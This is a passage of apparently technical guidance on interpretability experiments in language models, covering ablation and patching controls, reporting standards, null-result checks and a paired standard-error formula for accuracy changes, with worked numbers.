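A null result from removing a component doesn't refute the claim that it contributes to the answer when the model runs normally. GPT-2's three name movers help write the answer in normal runs, even though removing all of them lowers the logit difference by only 11%.

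### What to report

Readers can judge rival explanations only if a study reports enough about each item. A short standard would include:

- the clean, gold and generated answers for every item, with clean-answer probability, generated-answer confidence and correctness before and after the intervention
- the same measures for a repeated clean run and for the corrupted run before patching, along with the accuracy expected by chance and, for written reasoning, a question-only control
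- a random-patch control that affects as many components at a similar depth, with several random draws
- the number of answers that changed from right to wrong, from wrong to right, and from one wrong answer to another
- an interval for every rate and average

A random control needs more than one draw because results can vary widely between draws. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, holding eight selected heads at their clean outputs after removing the name movers caused a loss of 0.90 logits. Doing the same with random sets of eight heads caused an average loss of 0.27, with a spread of 0.37. The researchers also used a stricter control for their search method. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused. Removing these sets did not reveal the backup heads (ranking score 0.40, against about 0.94 for the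 real name movers), so the size of the damage could not explain the original result.

Null results need a check that the intervention worked. Bhutani and colleagues confirmed that their code ran at each chosen place, that zeroing the activations there changed at least one answer, and that restoring the full clean state at the earliest place reproduced the clean answer. For claims about a whole circuit, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues) sets out formal criteria that the circuit should meet.

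The interval for a change in accuracy should use the fact that both runs answer the same questions. If b answers out of n become wrong and c become right, the standard error of the change is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Suppose an ablation lowers accuracy from 70% to 61% on 200 questions, with 30 answers becoming wrong and 12 becoming right. Comparing the two runs question by question gives a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the drop runs from about 3 to 15 points. Treating the runs as separate samples would give an interval from just below zero to 18 points, which would leave open whether accuracy had fallen.

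This formula assumes the questions are independent. Bhutani and colleagues had several versions of each question about the same image, with the answer options in different orders. They counted the majority result for each image and calculated their intervals by resampling images instead of questions.
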